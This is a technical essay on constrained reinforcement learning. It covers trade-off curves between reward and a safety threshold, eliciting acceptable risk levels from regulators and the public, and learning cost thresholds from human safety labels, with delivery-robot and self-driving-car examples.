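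For the robot, the curve's slope is 5/3 = 1.67 between d = 1 and d = 4, 2/6 = 0.33 between d = 4 and d = 10, and zero above 10. The curve has a kink at d = 4, so any multiplier from 0.33 to 1.67 is valid there. For example, λ = 1 gives the line 4 + d, which touches the curve at d = 4, where both equal 8, and lies above it elsewhere. At d = 5 the line is at 9 and the curve is at 8.33, and at d = 2 the line is at 6 and the curve is at 4.67.

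Primal-dual training thus estimates the threshold's shadow price as well as a policy, provided the multiplier has converged. Where the curve of performance against the threshold has a kink, one run may correctly end with a multiplier of 0.5 and another with 1.5. Stakeholders considering d = 4 need the slope on each side, because tightening the limit by one incident would lose the operator five times as much as loosening it by one would gain.

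### What the price depends on

A slope of 1.67 points per trip for each incident per 100 trips means that the operator gives up 167 points to prevent one incident. The victim's loss may be far larger or smaller.

The measured performance loss from tightening a threshold depends on what the reward function includes. If the reward covers only the operator's revenue, the measured loss leaves out both any value that pedestrians place on quieter streets and any annoyance customers feel at delays, unless that annoyance reduces revenue. The loss can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. If A's reward rises from 10 to 13, as in the earlier example, the slope between 4 and 10 rises from 0.33 to 0.83, although the streets are as dangerous as before.

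The shadow price also depends on which policies the robot can learn. Suppose better sensors make a fourth policy possible, with a reward of 7 and 2 incidents per 100 trips. Tightening the limit from 4 to 2 now lowers the reward by 1 point per trip instead of 3.33. However, the slope between 1 and 2 rises from 1.67 to 4, because the reward at 2 is now higher. The new robot does at least as well as the old one at every threshold, so a higher shadow price doesn't mean that the technology has got worse. Comparing V(d) at the same d is a better test of progress. A limit that seemed to sacrifice too much reward last year may be acceptable now, which is a good reason to recompute the curve before renewing a permit.

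### Separate runs and constrained searches

For a small problem with known probabilities, a linear programme gives V(d) exactly at each threshold. For larger problems, the simplest approach is to train a new policy for each value of d. In *HASARD*, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) did this for tasks built on the video game Doom, such as collecting health items while avoiding poison. They trained a standard primal-dual learner at the default limit, a higher limit and a lower one. Stricter limits gave lower rewards, and on some tasks the change in reward was out of proportion to the change in the limit.

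Three thresholds are too few to locate a kink. For the delivery robot, runs at d = 1, 5.5 and 10 would give slopes of 1.22 and 0.33, but they wouldn't show that the slope changes at d = 4. More thresholds take more computing, though. Each of Tomilin and colleagues' main runs took 500 million simulation steps and about two hours, and they repeated every experiment with five random seeds. At that rate, ten thresholds would take about 100 hours on one machine.

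The operator can also vary the weight on cost, but evenly spaced weights can waste runs. Suppose the operator does six training runs, with weights on reward of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and the remainder on avoiding incidents. These correspond to λ = 0, 0.25, 0.67, 1.5, 4 and infinity. The six runs produce policies A, A, B, B, C and C.

*Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of weights like this only as a starting point. To fill the gaps between the resulting policies, its method, C-MORL, selects the policies whose neighbours are furthest away and trains each one further, improving one objective while requiring the others to keep at least a share β of their current returns. (In the notation of costs, J_C is minus the return of another objective, and d is minus β times its current return.) These thresholds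 are used only temporarily, to explore the curve, so they don't have to be acceptable to stakeholders.

Liu and colleagues tested C-MORL on ten benchmarks with two to nine objectives. They measured hypervolume, the size of the region between the policies found and a fixed poor reference point. Hypervolume grows as the policies improve or cover more of the trade-off. C-MORL had the highest average hypervolume on all ten benchmarks. Its lead was clear on a two-objective hopping robot (1.39 against 1.26 for the next best, in units of 100,000) but negligible on a two-objective walking robot (3.13 against 3.10, each with a spread of at least 0.20). With nine objectives, three of the competing methods exceeded the 100-hour limit.

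A value of β = 0.9 worked best in their tests, but a proportional rule could be too loose for rare harms. If the delivery operator records safety as incident-free trips, policy B scores 96 out of 100. Keeping 90% of that score requires 86.4 incident-free trips, which permits 13.6 incidents, so every policy on the robot's curve meets the requirement. The operator would need β much closer to 1, or a slack measured directly in incidents.

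### Planning with whole curves

Threshold UCT computes trade-off curves while the system is operating. Before each decision, it simulates possible futures and arranges them in a tree. At each point in the tree, it stores the corners of an estimated trade-off curve instead of the single estimated value that ordinary planners of this kind store. To work out the curve for an action, it combines the curves of the possible next states according to their probabilities and adds the immediate cost and reward. It then pools the curves of all available actions and discards any point that a mixture of others can beat.

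To choose an action, the planner finds the corners on either side of the threshold d, with costs c_l and c_h, and picks the higher-cost one with probability (d − c_l)/(c_h − c_l). For the delivery robot at d = 5, this probability is (5 − 4)/(10 − 4) = 1/6, so the robot should use A on one-sixth of its trips.

The planner must then update the remaining threshold in a way that accounts for luck. Suppose the threshold is 5 and the robot takes a gamble that costs 8 or nothing with equal probability. If the planner subtracted the cost incurred, the robot could incur 5 more after a win and would already be over the limit after a loss, so its expected cost could reach (5 + 8)/2 = 6.5. The gamble's expected cost is 4 however it turns out, so Threshold UCT leaves an average of only 1 for what follows.

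Kurečka and colleagues tested the planner on grid mazes with gold and traps, and on a simulation of Manhattan traffic in which a vehicle accepts maintenance jobs and each late job adds 0.1 to the cost. On the Manhattan task, the average cost was within the threshold in about 74% of 600 configurations. In all 600, a statistical test ruled out an expected cost more than 0.05 above the threshold, or half the cost of one late job. Overruns this small may be acceptable for maintenance jobs, but the average cost exceeded the threshold in about a quarter of configurations, which would be a problem for a city that had set a hard limit.

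### Policies that take the threshold as an input

A single policy π(a | s, d) that takes the threshold d as an input would be more convenient for stakeholder meetings. The operator could move a slider from 4 incidents to 2 and show the resulting behaviour without retraining.

Brahmanage and Kumar's method, budget-conditioned reachability, learns such a policy from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. It first estimates Q_C*(s, a), the lowest expected cost that can follow action a in state s. It then adds a remaining budget δ to the state and trains an ordinary learner to maximise reward using only actions with Q_C*(s, a) ≤ δ. After each step, the budget becomes

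δ′ = V_C*(s′) + (δ − Q_C*(s, a))/γ,

which is the least cost still to come plus the slack that the action left over. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that, with exact estimates, every policy that follows these rules meets the original threshold on average. The method needs no multiplier, and its first stage also gives the lowest feasible threshold.

The restriction on actions can be stricter than the threshold requires. If the delivery robot chooses among A, B and C once at the start of a trip, a budget of 5 rules out A, even in a mix that uses it on only one sixth of trips. Performance then follows the staircase instead of the concave curve. The loss should be smaller when a run consists of many small decisions. In a grid world where Brahmanage and Kumar could compute the exact optimum, their method performed only slightly worse than the optimum, and the gap closed as the movements became less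 random.

They also compared the method with four others that accept different thresholds, on 38 simulated tasks. CDT predicts actions with a sequence model, CAPS switches between several trained policies as the remaining budget shrinks, and CCAC and LSPC use generative models of the recorded behaviour. The table shows cost as a multiple of the requested limit, averaged over three thresholds and three training seeds.

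| Method | Tasks over the limit, of 38 | 21 navigation and running tasks | 8 ball, car, drone and ant tasks | 9 driving tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 17 | 1.06 | 1.04 | 0.80 |
| CAPS | 4 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| CCAC | 16 | 3.18 | 1.07 | 0.07 |
| LSPC | 18 | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.24 |
| Budget-conditioned reachability | 0 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

Averaging over thresholds can hide misses, even in a record as impressive as 38 out of 38. A policy whose costs were 0.3, 0.3 and 1.8 times its three limits would average 0.8 and count as safe. On one button-pressing task, the new method's relative cost averaged 0.79 with a spread of 2.10. Costs can't be negative, so some results must have been far above the limit. Performance was also sensitive to training settings. On BallRun, in which a ball has to move fast, raising one parameter from 0.5 to 0.6 increased the relative cost from 0.07 to 3.30.

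A policy that uses much less than its limit can also distort the estimate of V(d). On BallRun the new method used 6% of the permitted cost and earned a reward of 0.20, while CCAC used 84% and earned 0.40. Someone who plotted the new method's reward against the requested limit would conclude that this limit halves performance. Similarly, if the delivery robot received a limit of 4 but drove as if it were 2.28 (57% of 4), it would earn at most 5.13, and stakeholders would think that a limit of 4 lowers reward by nearly 3 points more than it does. Operators should therefore plot reward against measured cost.

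### How poor training makes a limit look expensive

V(d) is the best reward that any policy can earn at threshold d, so a trained policy gives only a lower bound on it, apart from measurement error. The gap can be large. On the easiest level of a HASARD task about shooting moving targets without hurting bystanders, one constrained learner earned a reward of 29.09 at a cost of 5.61, while another earned 43.27 at a cost of 5.03. A developer who had tried only the first would have overestimated how much reward must be given up for safety.

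Training the same learner differently can matter just as much. On the hardest level of the health-item task, Tomilin and colleagues' agent earned a reward of 6.65 after 300 million steps. An agent that spent the same number of steps working up through the three levels earned 18.82. Its cost was also higher, at 4.90 against 3.89, so a little of the gain may have come from using more of the allowance. On the shooting task, the same change raised the reward from 11.46 to 15.32 while the cost fell slightly, so that explanation doesn't apply there.

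In Kurečka and colleagues' Manhattan test, a planner based on a Lagrange multiplier met the thresholds more often than Threshold UCT but collected up to ten times less reward. It skipped almost every maintenance job, which they attribute partly to the multiplier converging too slowly. Plotting performance against the threshold with that planner would make the limits seem to rule out nearly all maintenance work.

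Poor policies can even produce a convincing trade-off curve. Brahmanage and Kumar tested ship-steering policies on traffic records from the Singapore Strait, measuring the share of time a ship spent within 555 metres of another and how often it reached its goal.

| Who steered | Time close to another ship | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| CCAC | 11% | 0% |
| LSPC | 17% | 23% |
| CAPS | 23% | 73% |
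| Budget-conditioned reachability | 26% | 88% |
| Human captains | 30% | 100% |

CCAC's ships probably failed to arrive because they steered badly, since they averaged 21 metres per second, against 4.4 for the captains. A better policy might well keep its distance from other ships 89% of the time and still arrive, so the table may not show a real trade-off between keeping further away and arriving.

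The true V(d) never falls as the limit loosens, so if a measured curve does fall, training has failed somewhere. If a point lies below the line between two others, a mix of the policies at those two points gives a higher reward at the same limit without further training. Suppose the delivery robot's runs give rewards of 3, 3.5 and 8 at d = 1, 2 and 4. Mixing the outer two policies gives 4.67 at d = 2, so that limit lowers the reward by 3.33 points relative to d = 4, rather than the 4.5 estimated from the middle run.

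These checks can't detect a shortfall that affects the whole curve. In Liu and colleagues' tests on the hopping robot, doubling the training steps increased the hypervolume by about 4%, so the earlier curve was too low even though it came from the best method in the comparison. If training falls further short at loose limits than at strict ones, the curve will understate how much performance is lost under a strict limit. An operator who wants a loose limit has little reason to keep improving the policies at strict ones, so stakeholders should ask how much training went into each point and whether anyone else has tried to improve on it.

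## Asking stakeholders for an acceptable level

Once the operator has a trade-off curve, it can ask a stakeholder for a threshold. Suppose that the city's permit office is the only stakeholder whose view counts. The operator could ask the office to name an acceptable incident rate, to choose a point on the curve, to accept or reject a robot that its staff have watched, or to say how the robot should compare with something familiar, such as bicycle couriers. The office may well give a different threshold depending on which of these it is asked to do.

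### Naming a number

Stakeholders can be asked directly, "How many incidents per 100 trips would you accept?" The question is quick to ask, but an obvious answer is zero, which no policy can meet because even policy C causes one incident per 100 trips. An official who says 3 gives a usable answer, but she may not know that a limit of 4 would raise the reward from 6.33 to 8 per trip, or that a limit of 5 would add only 0.33 more.

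Regulators have had more practice at setting acceptable levels of risk. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which oversees risks from work, treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for workers, and one above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for members of the public on whom others impose it. It regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, a firm must keep the risk as low as is reasonably practicable, which means adding precautions until their cost is out of proportion to the benefit.

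The upper limit works like a threshold d and the duty below it works like a weight, so an office that wants this arrangement has to supply two numbers. Suppose the permit office sets a limit of 5 incidents per 100 trips and values preventing an incident at 50 points of reward. With the limit alone, the robot could stay at 5. The duty to go further would bring it down to 4, because each incident prevented between 5 and 4 loses only 33 points. Below 4, each one loses 167 points, more than three times its assumed value, and the office would have to decide whether that is disproportionate.

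HSE's figures are risks per person per year, so the operator would also have to convert them. If one incident in 100,000 is fatal, a million trips a year under policy B cause 0.4 deaths a year on average. In a city of 200,000 people, that is an average risk of 1 in 500,000 per person, slightly too high to be broadly acceptable. People who live next to the depot face a higher risk.

HSE calls its figures guidelines and admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". Even in construction, a worker's yearly risk of death was only 1 in 21,438 in 1999–2000, and public concern often settles a case before the limits matter. Domestic gas killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year, but HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords were avoiding simple safety checks. HSE considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its estimated frequency is above once in 5,000 years. It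 based this limit on ministers' earlier judgment that the risk from the industrial site at Canvey Island on the Thames was just tolerable after improvements.

### Choosing a point on the curve

The operator could instead show the office several limits and the reward at each. If the office prefers a limit of 4 incidents to limits of 2 and 5, it implicitly values preventing an incident at between 33 and 167 points. The office also sees how much reward it is giving up, unlike an official who names a limit without seeing the alternatives.

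However, the choice of options can influence the answer. A limit of 4 looks lax on a menu of 1, 2 and 4 but strict on a menu of 4, 7 and 10. Someone who leans towards the middle option would choose 2 from the first menu and 7 from the second. Showing the whole feasible range avoids the largest distortions. The operator should also translate reward into delivery times and prices, because reward points are not useful to a permit office.

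### Accepting or rejecting one level at a time

Many people find it easier to judge a robot they have watched, but a short demonstration reveals little about how often incidents happen. If incidents occur independently, with at most one per trip, ten trips under policy A will have no incidents 35% of the time, and ten trips under policy B will have none 66% of the time. An official who sees ten clean trips can't tell which policy she is watching. A demonstration can show her how fast the robot passes people and what a typical incident looks like, but the operator has to tell her the incident rate.

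A stakeholder who is given an incident rate and a demonstration can say whether she accepts that rate, so the operator can find her limit by bisection. The operator first checks that she accepts 1 incident per 100 trips and rejects 10. Each further question tests the middle of the remaining range, which halves it. After n of these questions the range is 9/2ⁿ wide, so narrowing it to 0.5 or less takes five questions (9/32 = 0.28).

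Suppose a stakeholder's true limit is 4.3. She rejects 5.5, accepts 3.25, rejects 4.38, accepts 3.81 and accepts 4.09. Her limit must be between 4.09 and 4.38, and the operator should use 4.09, the highest level she has accepted.

If each answer is wrong one time in ten, all five are right only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. Bisection never returns to a question she got wrong, and an early mistake does the most damage. If she accepts 5.5 by accident and then answers correctly, she rejects every higher level she is asked about, and the search ends between 5.5 and 5.78.

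One fix is to ask each question up to three times and take the majority answer. The majority is wrong with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, so all five results are right 87% of the time. The operator asks a third time only when the first two answers differ, so the average is about 11 questions. This calculation assumes independent mistakes, but someone who hears the same question twice in a row will probably repeat her answer, so the operator should mix up the order and use different demonstrations.

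A Bayesian estimate makes better use of the answers. The operator starts with a probability for every possible limit t, perhaps spread evenly from 1 to 10, and updates it after each answer:

new probability of t ∝ old probability of t × (0.9 if t agrees with the answer, 0.1 if it does not).

The next question tests the median, the level with half the probability on each side. Suppose again that the official accepts 5.5 by mistake. The probability that her limit is below 5.5 falls from 50% to 10%. She then correctly rejects 7.5, 6.39 and 5.77, and that probability rises to 18%, then 32%, then 58%. The median is now 4.86, so the search has gone back below 5.5 without anyone having to notice the mistake. The method also shows how uncertain the final estimate is. People probably make more mistakes near their limit than far from it, so the operator can replace the fixed 0.9 and 0.1 with probabilities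 that depend on how far the tested level is from the limit.

Neither repair helps if the official is judging the whole service instead of the harm alone. Bisection assumes that someone who accepts one level of harm accepts every lower one, which is reasonable if she is judging only the harm. But suppose she scores the service by subtracting 1 point per trip for each incident per 100 trips, and another 3 points for clutter on the pavement. At d = 2 the robot earns 4.67, which leaves −0.33, so she rejects it. At d = 4 it earns 8, which leaves 1, so she accepts. After her rejection at 2, bisection would move towards 1, as if she had asked for fewer incidents, but the service is even worse there. Asking her why she said no would reveal this error.

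Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number given, may also pull stakeholders' answers towards 5.5 if the search starts there. The operator can check for this by running a second search from 2.5 or 8 and seeing whether it ends at the same level.

### Comparing with a human driver

A standard of "no worse than a human" sounds easier to judge than a rate. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes this approach, requiring self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) used six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk to find out what the public thinks of this standard.

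Participants disagreed about how well people drive. Most drivers thought the majority of drivers were careful and competent, while none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. One participant in Stirling wanted vehicles to be better than the top 5% of drivers, and another thought half of all drivers already met the standard. Accident statistics mostly reinforced what people already believed. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) summarises 2018 research that is consistent with this difference between drivers and non-drivers, since pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated vehicles more favourably than regular drivers did.

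Framing also changed the answers. The workshop participants accepted the standard only once they understood that it was higher than average driving, and the researchers acknowledge that their chart showing this may have increased support, even though the legal requirement stayed the same. Participants also described good driving as behaviour, such as leaving space or anticipating hazards, and rarely mentioned casualty rates. A developer who asked them for a collision threshold would be asking about something they don't normally use to judge a driver.

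A reference point is also less useful when people misjudge it. Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports a December 2024 survey of 1,000 people in the UK. In 2023, 29,711 people were killed or seriously injured on British roads, but 92% of respondents guessed too low, and the average guess was 11,402. To someone who believes the average guess, "as safe as now" means 62% fewer casualties than there really are.

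In the same survey, 3.7% of respondents would use a vehicle slightly less safe than a careful and competent driver. The share rose to 36.8% for one equally safe, 56.5% for one slightly safer, and about three in four for one much safer. The survey measured willingness to ride, and a pedestrian deciding what to allow on her street might answer differently. "Much safer" also doesn't define a threshold.

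In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent estimated acceptable risk levels indirectly. They told some participants in South Korea and China that future transport would use self-driving cars, and asked the others only about human drivers. Participants then rated a series of risks, such as one death per 10,000 people a year, from "never accept" to "fully accept". For each kind of car, they fitted a curve to the share of people who accepted each risk, then used it to find the risk that a given share would accept. The table gives these risks in deaths per million people a year.

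| | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Actual deaths on the roads | 85 | 188 |
| Acceptable to half, human drivers | 10 | 2.1 |
| Acceptable to half, self-driving cars | 2.2 | 0.5 |

Averaged over several acceptance rates, the acceptable risk of death was 5.5 times lower for self-driving cars than for human-driven cars in Korea and 4.7 times lower in China, which the researchers summarise as a demand that self-driving cars be four to five times as safe. For injuries, the ratio was 4.0 in Korea and 2.4 in China. Participants also found the current risks of driving unacceptable. Compared with actual deaths, self-driving cars would have to be 38 times as safe for half of the Korean participants to accept them, and 376 times as safe for half of the Chinese participants. A regulator that promised a level of risk the public finds acceptable would have to specify which of these multiples it meant.

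Small probabilities make such estimates fragile. Acceptance rose with the logarithm of safety, so cutting the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 gained about as much support as cutting it from 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million, though the first cut saves a thousand times as many lives. Perhaps people's limits vary that widely, or participants were mainly responding to the number of zeros. Either way, a modest difference in support implies a large difference in the threshold. If each tenfold rise in risk lowers support by 20 percentage points, a 14-point gap between human-driven and self-driving cars implies that their thresholds differ by a factor of 10^(14/20), or about 5.

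A more direct test only weakly supports the four-to-five-times figure. Liu, Wang and Vincent asked 120 young Koreans how acceptable they found the risk of a self-driving taxi described as five times as safe as a human-driven one. They rated it 4.61 on a ten-point scale, almost the same as the 4.62 an earlier group had given the human-driven taxi. But a self-driving taxi only as safe as a human-driven one had scored 4.01, so making it five times as safe added only 0.6 points. The researchers didn't test a taxi three or ten times as safe, which might have scored about the same as the one five times as safe.

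### Asking for a weight instead

Instead of asking stakeholders for a limit, the operator could ask how many points of reward they would give up to prevent an incident. Few studies compare the two kinds of answer, but *Human-Centric Active Perception for Autonomous Observation* (Kent and Chernova, 2020) does so for Astrobee, a free-flying camera robot on the International Space Station. The robot earns reward for a good view of an astronaut at work and incurs costs for risking a collision, for intruding and for using power. Each task lasts about 180 seconds and each cost is at most 180, so a limit of 180 has no effect.

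| What the robot should limit | Weights: view, collision, intrusion, power | Limits: collision, intrusion, power |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions only | 0.67, 0.33, 0, 0 | 1, 180, 180 |
| Collisions and power | 0.33, 0.41, 0, 0.26 | 1, 180, 40 |
| Collisions and intrusion | 0.35, 0.43, 0.22, 0 | 1, 20, 180 |
| All three | 0.27, 0.34, 0.17, 0.22 | 1, 20, 40 |

Adding a limit on power changes one limit in the right-hand column and three weights in the middle one. The weights change partly because each row must add up to 1. After dividing each row by its weight on the view, the intrusion and power weights hardly change from row to row. The relative weight on collisions still more than doubles, from 0.49 in the first row to about 1.25 in the others, even though the collision limit is 1 in every row.

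The two methods performed about equally well, but Kent and Chernova prefer limits because a developer can tell what each one does without trial runs. They also cite psychological research showing that people who look for a good enough option decide faster and have less regret than people who look for the best one. Their argument is reasonable, but they didn't ask any astronauts or developers to try both methods.

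Their own limits show how much the advantage depends on the unit. Hovering for the whole task uses 45 units of power, so a limit of 40 requires the robot to spend some time perched on a handrail. A limit of 20 on intrusion is much harder to picture because the cost falls exponentially with distance from the astronaut's head, so 20 could mean 20 seconds right beside it or three minutes some way off.

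Weights can also require less precision from stakeholders than limits do. A wide range of weights leads to policy B, so a permit official who can't decide between 50 and 150 points per incident doesn't need to choose. If she can't decide between limits of 3 and 5, the reward could be anywhere from 6.33 to 8.33. On a curve without the kink at d = 4, her uncertainty about the weight would affect the policy too. Asking her for both a limit and a weight is a useful check. If she wants a limit of 2 but gives an incident a weight of 50 points, her answers conflict, and the operator should show her what each implies.

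### Asking again after people have seen the robot

People might have no threshold in mind until they see the consequences, in which case a survey partly creates the number it reports. The workshops support this possibility, since an explanatory chart helped to win over sceptics. So does the gap between the number of road deaths people say they would accept and the number that occur on the roads they use every day. Attitudes also change over time. *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation* (Zhang and Steinbach) found that between 2019 and 2025 American drivers became more comfortable with fully automated trains and less comfortable with robotaxis.

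The usual reply is to show people the behaviour and ask again. *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (2026), a study covering 17 countries, recommends demonstrating the vehicles before measuring acceptance, and suggests that experience with them may change people's answers substantially. Liu, Wang and Vincent likewise list their participants' lack of such experience as a limitation. *Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) cites a related criticism that participatory machine learning often stops after collecting people's preferences once.

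But the later answer isn't necessarily better, because a month without incidents may make an official too relaxed, and one bad fall the day before may make them too cautious. The operator also has an interest in showing the robot at its best. The workshop participants distrusted information from manufacturers and most trusted independent certification and data on real-world outcomes, which suggests that someone other than the operator should choose the demonstrations.

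Suppose the permit office names a limit of 3 before a trial and 6 after it. It would be safer to keep the limit at 3 for now, ask what changed the office's mind, and ask for a limit again after a few more months of operation. Averaging the two answers to 4.5 would hide the disagreement. If officials have learned that most incidents are harmless brushes against a sleeve, 6 may be the better-informed answer. If they have simply stopped noticing the robot, 6 may not reflect the experience of the people it bumps into.

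## Learning a threshold from safety labels and comparisons

An official who can't name an acceptable incident rate may still be able to watch recordings of the robot and say which ones she would accept. Several methods infer a constraint from such judgments of trajectories. A trajectory is the record of states and actions in one run, which for the delivery robot might be a week of 100 trips. These methods are mainly used when nobody has managed to write down a cost function, so most of them have to learn the cost of each step as well as the threshold.

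### Why comparisons need a safety label

The usual way to learn from comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model. Let Ĉ(τ) be the learned total cost of trajectory τ. The model assumes that a person who is asked which of two trajectories is safer will choose τ₁ with probability

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = σ(Ĉ(τ₂) − Ĉ(τ₁)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Suppose the official compares weeks with 2, 4 and 9 incidents and usually prefers the week with fewer. Learned costs of 0, 1 and 3 might fit her answers well, but 10, 11 and 13 would fit them equally well because the formula uses only the differences between costs. We also can't tell from her answers whether she would accept all three weeks, some or none.

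A safety label is a yes-or-no judgement of whether one trajectory is acceptable. Li and colleagues treat it as a comparison with an imaginary trajectory whose cost is exactly at the threshold. If that trajectory has a learned cost of 0, then

P(τ is safe) = σ(0 − Ĉ(τ)) = σ(−Ĉ(τ)).

A trajectory with a learned cost of −2 is acceptable with probability 88%, one at 0 with probability 50%, and one at 2 with probability 12%. Adding 10 to every cost would make all three look unacceptable, so the labels determine the zero point, which comparisons alone do not. Ordinary constrained training can then use the condition J_Ĉ ≤ 0.

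The delivery robot's operator already counts incidents, so it needs to learn only two numbers, a and t, in Ĉ = a(N − t). Here N is the number of incidents in the week, t is the number at which the official accepts half the weeks, and a measures how sharply her answers change around t. If she accepts nearly every week with 5 incidents and rejects nearly every week with 6, t is about 5.5. Learning a and t takes far fewer labels than training a neural network to recognise incidents from scratch, so a developer with a good count should use this approach.

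### A budget that the labels cannot determine

It may seem more natural to learn the threshold as a separate number. Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, tried this with a model that has a cost ĉ for each step and a budget b̂, and predicts

P(τ is safe) = σ(b̂ − Σ_t ĉ(s_t, a_t)).

The labels can't determine b̂, because adding the same constant to the budget and to the total cost doesn't change any prediction. For example, a week with a cost of 3 under a budget of 5 has the same probability of being acceptable, σ(2) or 88%, as a week with a cost of 103 under a budget of 105.

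This ambiguity is harmless as long as training also uses only the difference between cost and budget, which is why Li and colleagues can set the threshold to 0. But it would be misleading to report the learned budget to stakeholders as the number of incidents they tolerate. Discounting causes a further problem because, in Low and Kumar's model, the predicted label depends on the undiscounted sum of costs, while the constraint in training uses the discounted sum. Suppose the learned budget rises by 10 and the cost of each of 1,000 steps rises by 0.01. The predictions stay the same, but with γ = 0.99 the discounted cost rises by only about 1, so the constraint allows the policy about 9 more units of discounted cost with no basis in the labels.

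In tests on 12 simulated tasks with a true limit of 25, policies trained with this model went over the limit on seven. On Hopper, a one-legged running robot, the average cost was 284. The tests don't show how much of the excess came from the ambiguity and how much from other errors in the learned costs.

### Scores for individual steps

Low and Kumar's main method, TraCeS, drops the separate budget. Let p_t be the estimated probability that the trajectory is acceptable up to and including step t, with p = 1 before the run starts. The safety score of step t is

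q_t = p_t / p_(t−1).

If p goes from 0.98 to 0.98 to 0.49, the last two scores are 1 and 0.5, so the drop is attributed to the final step. Multiplying all the scores gives the probability for the whole trajectory, so the scores can be learned from labels on whole trajectories alone. The network also keeps a running summary of the past, since the same bump may be harmless early in a run but unsafe once the total is close to the limit.

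No score can exceed 1, so good behaviour later in a run can't make up for an earlier violation. This is reasonable for collisions and holds whenever costs can't be negative.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so −log q_t can serve as an ordinary cost. Low and Kumar want at least 90% of trajectories to be acceptable, and they train with the condition

E[Σ_t −log q_t] ≤ −log 0.9 ≈ 0.105.

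Any policy that meets this condition also has an average estimated probability of at least 0.9, because the average of a logarithm is never above the logarithm of the average. But the condition can be much stricter than requiring that average. If the model gives good runs a probability of 1 and bad runs a probability of 0.01, each bad run has a cost of 4.6, and at most 2.3% of runs can be bad. Discounting, which Low and Kumar add to keep the sum finite in endless runs, loosens the condition. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 300 counts for 5% of its full cost.

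Someone therefore still has to choose what share of trajectories must be acceptable. Low and Kumar chose 0.9 because requiring every trajectory to be acceptable would make the policy very conservative. That is a sensible engineering choice, but deciding whether to tolerate one unacceptable trajectory in ten is the same kind of value judgement as choosing d. The trained policy's actual share of acceptable trajectories may also be quite different from the one the stakeholders chose.

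TraCeS kept the average cost within the limit on all 12 tasks, at between 11.3 and 24.7. PPO-Lagrangian, a standard primal-dual learner that was given the true costs and the limit, went slightly or moderately over the limit on five tasks. TraCeS's reward was between 79% and 99% of PPO-Lagrangian's on eleven tasks and 54% higher on Hopper, where PPO-Lagrangian's results varied widely.

A script supplied all the labels by adding up the true costs. It can distinguish 25 collisions from 26, but we can't expect a person watching a long recording to do the same. Each task used between 2,627 and 8,832 labelled trajectories, in addition to the labelled data for pre-training. At half a minute per label, a person would need about 22 hours to label even the smallest of these sets. To save labels, TraCeS requests them only for the trajectories where its estimate is most uncertain. Labelling every trajectory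 gave similar results on most tasks.

Under these scores, the few steps just after the running total passes 25 receive most of the blame. This is because a run is labeled acceptable with 25 collisions and unacceptable with 26, even though the twenty-sixth collision is no worse than the first for the people the robot hits.

### Costs that are too low for the worst runs

Labels determine the sign of a trajectory's learned cost much better than its size. Suppose a labeller accepts nine runs and rejects one. One model could give each accepted run a cost of −1 and the rejected run a cost of 1, for an average of −0.8, which meets the condition J_Ĉ ≤ 0. Another could give the accepted runs the same costs but the rejected run a cost of 15, for an average of 0.6, which violates it. Both models classify all ten runs correctly.

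Li and colleagues argue that the standard Bradley-Terry model tends to underestimate the costs of bad runs. It learns a fairly symmetric distribution of costs, while the true distribution often has a heavy tail because one collision leads to more. The learned average is therefore too low, and training produces a policy that meets the learned constraint but violates the true one.

Their method, PbCRL, adds a dead zone of width δ above the threshold. For trajectories that the labeller rejected, the training loss uses σ(Ĉ − δ) in place of σ(Ĉ), so a learned cost just above 0 is no longer enough. For a rejected trajectory with Ĉ = 1, the standard loss pushes the cost up with a gradient of size σ(−1) = 0.27, and a dead zone of δ = 1 raises this to σ(0) = 0.5. Li and colleagues prove that, from the same starting point and with the same step size, every rejected trajectory ends up with a higher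 cost than without the dead zone. The proof shows that the tail of the learned costs becomes heavier, but not that it matches the true tail.

The experiments compared PbCRL with the standard Bradley-Terry model and with PPO-Lagrangian trained on the true costs. A script again supplied the labels, answering 20,000 queries per task. The table shows the average true cost of the trained policies, and the last column gives PbCRL's return as a share of PPO-Lagrangian's.

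| Task | Limit | True costs known | Standard Bradley-Terry | PbCRL | PbCRL's relative return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 4.82 | 5.58 | 4.66 | 90% |
| Walker2d | 5 | 4.88 | 4.91 | 4.62 | 87% |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5.03 | 5.89 | 4.85 | 89% |
| Goal | 20 | 20.70 | 26.97 | 18.50 | 100% |
| Push | 35 | 36.17 | 41.85 | 34.86 | 67% |
| Button | 40 | 38.25 | 50.78 | 37.51 | 97% |

Policies trained with the standard model exceeded the limit on five of the six tasks, by about a quarter on Button and a third on Goal. Policies trained with PbCRL stayed within it on all six. The models' classification accuracy would not have revealed the problem. On Button, the standard model classified about 82% of trajectories correctly and PbCRL about 80%.

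PbCRL's loss also includes a term that rewards variety in the learned costs, but the dead zone seems to be what keeps the policy within the limit. On Goal, removing that term left the cost almost unchanged at 18.4, while removing the dead zone (δ = 0) raised it to 28.05.

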